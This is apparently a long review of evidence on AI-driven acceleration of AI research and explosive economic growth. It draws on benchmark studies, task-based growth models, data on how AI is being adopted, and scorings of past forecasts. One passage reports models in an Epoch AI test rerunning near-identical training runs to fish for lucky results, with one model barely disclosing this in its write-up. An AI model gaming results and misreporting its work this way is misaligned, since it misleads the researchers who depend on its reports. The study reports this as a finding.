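Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, which is surprisingly close. But surveys are a poor way to measure this. METR (2026) warned in May that surveys tend to show larger productivity gains than field experiments do, and mentioned people who overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR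 researcher giving a personal opinion, worked from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

The gap between 2 and 12 matters because, under the assumptions of Cotra's first two steps, a fourfold speed-up of labour would raise the overall pace by 50–70%, and a twofold one by only 20–30%. So if the lower figures are still right, either METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high or something besides AI is causing much of it. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it attributes most of the current speed-up to AI.

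Even a true doubling wouldn't show whether an explosion is coming. In the feedback model, research effort jumps when AI first becomes useful, and progress jumps with it whatever λ/β is. The ratio only affects what happens next. If it is low, the pace falls back as ideas get harder to find. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic was presumably still adding chips throughout, so its experience doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply.

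People also still do essential parts of the work. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". By Anthropic's own count in August, Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The full loop, in which research effort rises automatically as the software improves, hasn't started.

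### Can better judgement make up for scarce chips?

If chips for experiments are scarce, it matters how much a researcher learns from each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by writing eight new research problems, such as choosing data for pre-training, and giving each AI model 40 hours on a single H100, a type of AI chip. The model being tested only chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and used the best attempt on each problem as the standard.

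A model's score is its *compute multiplier*. If the expert uses 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model uses 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If the faster pace carried over to research at the leading companies and lasted a year, it would be like running every experiment sixteen times as fast on the same hardware.

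When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the 51% probability rose to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Caution is warranted because the problems gave fast, clear feedback on one chip, while much of the research at leading companies gives slower, less clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems, and an older model's multiplier fell by a similar share, so the trend might be just as fast on messier work.

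Jaffe and Sherburn also used the same runs to measure how good each model's final answer was, regardless of how much chip time it had used. This result is less favourable to an explosion, because the measure has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have become much quicker at reaching results that experts can reach, but the quality of their best work is improving at the old pace. Greater speed lets a fixed supply of chips produce more research, but an explosion that runs through many doublings would eventually need improvements in quality as well.

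### Weak results on open-ended research

AI has done much worse when researchers have asked it for an invention or a complete paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method. Epoch AI judged their work against a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

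Sol's method, which seems to copy older techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described the reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. A company would have to check all of this work by hand, which would reduce the labour saved. Two newer models had probably seen the original paper in training but still couldn't fully match its results, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

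In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for AI use and further credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

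The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the agents failed on judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both spent less than half of their AI budget. An AI reviewer available to the agents rejected draft after draft, often for the same faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

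These tests were small, and the reviewers in the second one knew that AI had written the papers. The models are also out of date. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.5, so a newer agent might well do better. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agreed about 77% of the time.

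Patel's best reply is that AI companies may not need much open-ended research. Jaffe and Sherburn's data lend this some support. They classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a component that was truly new to the literature, but they found none among the human experts' solutions either. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified one. If ordinary progress in AI consists mostly of such work, a machine that can do it continuously could advance AI considerably without inventing anything.

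Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-specified scores. This is probably the most important unknown in the argument. Anthropic's acceleration suggests that a good deal of progress comes from work AI can already help with, but it doesn't show that this work will last through ten doublings. The combinations of known ideas might run out, and β in the feedback model would then rise at the point where an explosion requires it to stay low.

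The evidence could also become less clear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Learning on the job, and robots

A reader of Patel's essay asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day, because what the reader saw at work looked nothing like what the essay described. Results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) support the reader's doubt. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. People get better at a job by remembering what went wrong last month and what their colleagues care about, and current models do this badly.

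Patel accepts nearly all of this, and says AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he argues that the loop needs AI to be good at only one occupation, where results are unusually easy to check, and that the resulting progress would then fix the weakness everywhere else. His argument works if AI research doesn't depend on learning on the job. Kirgis and colleagues' agents give some reason for doubt, since they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. We would expect a human researcher who worked that way to learn from it by the next project.

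A lack of good robots can limit how far the loop goes, but it can't stop the loop from starting, because improving a training algorithm doesn't require robots. Chip factories and power stations have to be physically built, so a software explosion that ran short of chips would have to wait for people to make more. Very capable AI might shorten that wait by designing better robots or directing human workers. But machines still have to be manufactured and tested in the real world, and faster thinking speeds up only part of that.

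## How much would very capable AI speed up economic growth?

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from almost nothing to a tenfold acceleration or more. The US economy normally grows by about 2% a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, including Goldman Sachs' 1.5 and Daron Acemoglu's 0.07. The other two, 18 points from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and 30 from Epoch AI, come from models in which machines take over most or all work.

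People in the AI industry tend to give numbers near the top of that range. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite figures of 10–15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30% or more from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic tells people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, though two doublings in a decade would need only 15% a year. Although both economists call themselves extremely bullish on AI, they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% is a more reasonable guess.

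EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year before the end of 2033. The odds are four to one against, so the side betting on such a rise presumably thinks the chance is above 20%, and the other side thinks it's lower.

The most detailed survey of economists is in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists forecast US growth, both overall and under three scenarios for AI. The median economist expected 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, slightly above official projections. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists gave this scenario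 a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast under it was growth of 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 7% in the later period. People who work on AI in industry or policy gave a higher median of 5.3% for the late 2040s, still far below 30%.

The 14% is probably out of date, because the survey closed before most of the advances of 2026. The forecasts for the rapid scenario should have held up better, since they already assume such advances. Karger and colleagues also found that the economists disagreed about growth mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that forecasters mostly disagree about how capable AI will become.

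A less detailed Financial Times survey, described in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), found that 54% of 94 economists expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. That answer could mean annual growth that is one percentage point higher or ten points higher.

Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). This forecast is less dramatic than it first appears. Output is now about $34 trillion, so reaching $44 trillion would take growth of around 7% a year for four years, and less in real terms if that figure includes inflation.

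### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Economists who expect modest growth usually have a *task-based model* in mind. In these models, production requires many tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation means that machines take over a task. How much this raises total output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can compensate for a shortage of the rest. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit total output, in the way that a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses would still need nurses.

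Suppose that the economy has two equally important groups of tasks, desk work (*D*) and hands-on work (*H*), and half of the workers do each. With σ = ½, total output is

output = 1 / (½ × 1/*D* + ½ × 1/*H*)

At the start, *D* and *H* are both 1, so output is 1. AI then makes desk work free and unlimited, so 1/*D* falls to zero and output becomes 2 × *H*. If the desk workers stop working, *H* is still 1 and output only doubles, even though half of all tasks now cost nothing. If they all become nurses or electricians, and are as good as the existing ones, *H* rises to 2 and output quadruples.

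More generally, if machines make a share *f* of tasks free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−*f*))^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay in their current tasks. If the workers in the automated tasks all move to the remaining ones, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−*f*).

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
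|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Half | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Its size depends heavily on whether workers can move, and also on σ, which economists know only roughly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3. They calculate that if AI did all the work that software does now, with infinite productivity, US output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3, because software is only about 2% of the economy. If AI instead did half of everything people are paid to do, which is about a third of the economy, they find that output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 but more than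 triple at σ = 0.75.

The forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey are consistent with quite severe bottlenecks. The economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario is roughly one percentage point above their overall forecast. Over twenty years, an extra point of growth would leave output 22% higher. Jones and Tonetti get a similar gain from automating a third of the economy while the displaced workers do nothing else. But robots in the rapid scenario can help in any home or factory, so machines could do far more than a third of the work. The median forecast makes sense only if companies are very slow to use what AI can do, or if the remaining human tasks are unusually hard to do without.

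*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. But bottlenecks don't rule out fast growth for a while. An economy that quadruples over ten years grows by 15% a year, and one that grows tenfold over twenty years grows by 12% a year. The growth stops once the economy has absorbed the gain, unless new gains keep coming.

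### When machines also produce the ideas

A growing stock of ideas can keep raising output per person, because once somebody has invented a better battery, every factory can use the design. So far, people have had to produce the ideas. The number of researchers can't grow much faster than the population forever, and ideas get harder to find, which keeps long-run growth modest.

If machines can do research, a richer economy can buy more research, which makes it richer still. This loop is like the one between AI and AI research, but it also runs through farms, factories and laboratories, so many more bottlenecks could slow it. In a 2019 paper that Jones and Tonetti build on, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, though bottlenecks may prevent this. They took the pace of automation as given, whereas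 in Jones and Tonetti's model it depends on the stock of ideas. Better ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

A single number, which they call Φ, measures the strength of this loop. Suppose that output rises by 1% and the economy spends the usual share of it on research. The new ideas eventually raise output per person by a further Φ percent. Φ plays much the same part as the ratio λ/β did for AI research, so growth explodes if it's above 1. If it's below 1, growth per person settles at

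long-run growth = Φ × *n* / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. With population growing at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.5 gives long-run growth of 1%, while 0.9 gives 9% and 0.95 gives 19%.

Jones and Tonetti used historical data to project two possible futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of automation in US private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. They modeled each future both with and without the assumption that people will always have some essential work left.

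| | AI continues the past pattern | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in the coming decades | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosion, but only after about 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Very slow rise towards 19% | Infinite income before 2060 |
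| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

Infinite income here means growth too fast for the model to describe. The explosion in the second version still takes decades to arrive, because the tasks left to people hold output back until machines have taken over nearly all of them. In the first version, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, and whether some tasks will always need people makes no visible difference to growth for the next 75 years. For an investor considering a thirty-year bond, how quickly machines improve therefore matters much more than whether they eventually take over every task.

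The historical half of the paper supports the idea that automation drives growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, their total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have grown 87% less by 2023. This result depends on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they asked to list tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one by various dates. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines in private business improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. The paper is a preliminary draft, and precise dates for a growth explosion deserve little confidence.

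A bigger objection is that neither version includes the kind of AI that people with short timelines expect. The computer industry automated quickly, but with machines that couldn't do research or learn a new job by themselves. Bayesian Investor, a blogger, makes roughly this point in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work by 2030 and helps build capable robots a few years later, automation will be faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's data. But Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the bottleneck tasks. One such task is deciding which matrix to invert, which people still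 have to do even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

### The lowest estimate and the case for an explosion

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is still the best-known low forecast. He estimates that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would cut labour costs in those tasks by 27%. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%, but labour is only part of the cost of each task, so total factor productivity would rise by 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year gain to 0.53% because he expects many of the remaining tasks to be harder for AI to learn.

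Aghion and Simon Bunel replied by putting different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. Their reading of the evidence gave a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his annual figure. Comparisons with electricity in the 1920s and computers around 2000 gave 1.3 and 0.8 points a year. The formula also leaves out AI that does research, and it works better for small cost savings than for AI taking over whole occupations. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies published in 2023 and early 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now, so his result is best treated as an estimate of what early chatbots might have achieved.

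Several other low forecasts have the same origin. According to Cunningham's summaries, the IMF's estimate for Europe and one published by the European Central Bank both adapt Acemoglu's method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same 23%. The agreement among these forecasts is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

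Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the arguments makes the most thorough case for explosive growth. Karger and colleagues report that the pair put the chance of it at roughly 50% by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. That is a much longer timeline than Aschenbrenner's, and it allows for regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want. Erdil and Besiroglu's central idea is that an economy can produce more machines quickly but not more adult workers, so once machines can do the work, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can build them.

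Explosive growth needs robots, chips and power stations that produce their own value very quickly, as well as the ability to automate all work. A rough calculation uses Jones and Tonetti's model, in which the economy invests 20% of its output each year, 5% of its capital wears out, and the capital is worth about two and a half years of output. If machines suddenly did everything at today's productivity, the capital stock would grow by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is an ordinary rate. For 30% growth at the same rate of investment, the economy would have to produce the value of its entire capital stock in about seven months. If people invested half of everything they produced, it could take seventeen months.

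In Epoch AI's GATE model, which Erdil helped build, investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world output, and growth reaches 30% a year by 2035 with the default settings. But Erdil said in 2025 that he didn't personally predict US growth would average 30% over the next ten years, and that his own timeline for such growth was longer.

### How quickly can companies and institutions change?

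A model can show how much the economy would gain from automating a task without showing how long the automation will take. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks free and output rises tenfold, as in the example with σ = ½ and workers who don't switch tasks. Output grows by 26% a year if companies need ten years to make full use of AI, but by 6% a year if they need forty.

This delay is central to the slow-diffusion view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously but gradually. They argued that in many fields, people start using new AI methods decades after researchers invent them, largely for safety reasons. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly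 and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms more than technological progress will.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. So governments that want faster growth can shorten the delay.

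People who expect superintelligence reply that it will remove such obstacles. The sensible version of this reply is that earlier technologies couldn't reorganise a company. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors because people had to work out how to redesign factories around them. A very capable AI could do the redesigning itself, and if old companies were too slow, new ones run mostly by AI could take their customers. This argument is strong for software, advertising or finance, but weaker for medicine or housing, where new companies face the same trials and planning rules as old ones, and where some side effects of treatments take years to appear however clever the researcher is. If those sectors stay slow, the bottleneck arithmetic applies again, because people will spend a growing share of their money on what AI hasn't made cheap.

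The two sides could test the slow-diffusion view by watching lightly regulated industries where AI is already very good. If companies there still take a decade to reorganise, the view is probably right about the rest of the economy too.

### What has AI done to the economy so far?

AI has clearly affected spending, with US companies now putting about $840 billion a year into data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5% of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He concluded that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The accompanying stock market boom also made people richer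 and more willing to spend, and he estimated that the two together had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports. A server from Taiwan counts as American investment, then drops out of GDP when statisticians subtract imports. The Fed's model may also understate the effect. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show weak responses to any change, partly because it was estimated from calm periods.

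The boom could also reverse. If the data-centre spending and the gains in AI shares both disappeared, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Some economists fear a recession. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed by the Financial Times and Chicago's Booth School at the end of November most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and saw a collapse in AI spending as its likely cause. A collapse may well do more damage later, since Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could need investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032.

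Spending on data centres shows that companies expect AI to be useful, but the growth models are about whether people and machines produce more per hour, and the evidence for that is thin. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which they mostly completed in June. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. AI use is spreading rapidly, but most companies still use it lightly or not at all.

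Others read the same period differently. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the optimistic view in February, after productivity growth had doubled in 2025. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a July article by 冯 (2026), the INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov sees no AI miracle in the figures for 2024 and 2025 and says that productivity growth slowed in 2026. In the same article, Furman puts AI's total contribution since 2019 at perhaps half a percentage point. Output per hour grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that time, or about 14% altogether, so AI would account for only a small part of that growth.

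Furman thinks the figures are weak because companies are at very different stages of adopting AI. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but haven't yet benefited, which lowers their productivity. Most haven't used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and are gaining a lot. He expects the others to catch up, and thinks productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, though not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Even if AI models stopped improving today, he says, companies would still have most of the models' existing abilities left to exploit.

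## Whose forecasts have held up, and why do the sides not converge?

In October 2026, Todd checked old forecasts against events and concluded that nearly every kind of forecaster had underestimated how fast AI would improve over the previous 18 months. The forecasts came from Todd's March 2025 article, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the *AI 2027* scenario, and a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

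Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company heads mostly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
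| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average forecaster | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
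| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher thought it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. The panel answered this question in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025), about a year before OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 works out to about 6% a year. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and calls that forecast "woefully off".

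Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts being too slow. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but nobody knew whether this would last, so Todd often predicted a pace between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a low score doubles at a steady pace, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

The scoring is informal, and its timing makes underestimates easier to find. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by October, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high, but it can't be counted as a miss yet.

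### Other scorings

The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from its 2022 tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

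The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That would be a strong reason to trust the experts on AI if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. So the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI. The institute also found that people who did well on short-run questions didn't lean towards any particular view of the long-run risks.

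Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and on a test of machine-learning research. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and too low on tests of cybersecurity and computer use. The forecasters also expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total reached $30.4 billion.

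This is weaker evidence for short timelines than it seems, because within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no better than people who expected them later. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think the scores mean less. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but it was closer than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but that the best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, well below the 85% the scenario predicted by mid-2025.

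Company heads look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tally of prominent public predictions. By September, only one of its five settled predictions had come true. The failures include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Musk was plainly wrong. Amodei's prediction looks more like a timing error, at least within Anthropic, his own company. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Anthropic's report that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code. The tally counts a prediction that comes true late as a complete failure, whereas Todd counts it as a slight one. Five hand-picked predictions are weak evidence either way.

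Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their forecasts "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that people had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who shortens today's forecasts to correct for recent underestimates assumes that the last few years are a better guide than the years before.

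### Benchmark forecasts aren't growth forecasts

Most of these questions are about what AI can do. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But that prediction is consistent both with explosive growth in the 2030s and with no explosive growth at all, so its success doesn't favour either side.

Of the forecasts on record, those for AI revenue come closest to being economic forecasts, and even the optimists in Epoch AI's study guessed too low. The higher revenue shows that customers find AI more useful than forecasters expected. But $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of US output, and companies can spend that much on AI long before it changes economic growth.

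### The 2022 tournament and its follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the tournament ran for four months in four stages and offered incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

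One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Nobody can score such a forecast in time to award a prize, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the other group would say, which requires understanding its arguments. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster initially gave a probability of 5% and the median AI expert 25%. By the end, the experts were still at 25% but the superforecasters had dropped to 2.5%, so the experts' figure had gone from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

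Perhaps people with so many questions to answer hadn't had time to take in the other side's case. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The two sides still didn't converge, even though each participant spent 20 to 80 hours on the arguments and had to summarise the opposing case in a way its supporters accepted.

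The follow-up was about danger, so it's only indirect evidence about why people disagree over economic growth. But it suggested that part of the disagreement is about speed. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

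The Asterisk essay on technologists and economists, published in August 2026, argues that the sides don't converge because the arguments on both are weak. The essayist, who is sceptical of explosive growth and debated it in the same magazine in 2023, says the debate still consists of the same arguments about bottlenecks and slow adoption. Economic models don't settle it; Jones and Tonetti's, for instance, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. People therefore rely on their prior beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI.

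Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how this works. It uses odds, so a 5% chance is 1 to 19 and a 25% chance is 1 to 3:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the fast view is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a new piece of evidence is twice as likely if the fast view is true as if it is false. A sceptic's odds on the fast view rise from 1:19 (5%) to 2:19 (about 10%), and a believer's rise from 1:3 (25%) to 2:3 (40%). Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 30. The table shows what happens as more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength arrive.

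| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Believer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| 2 | 17% | 57% | 40 |
| 3 | 30% | 73% | 43 |
| 4 | 46% | 84% | 38 |
| 8 | 93% | 99% | 6 |

The gap between the two sides keeps growing until the third piece of evidence, and the sceptic doesn't consider the fast view more likely than not until the fifth. The two sides can therefore fail to converge after a few months of argument without either being stubborn.

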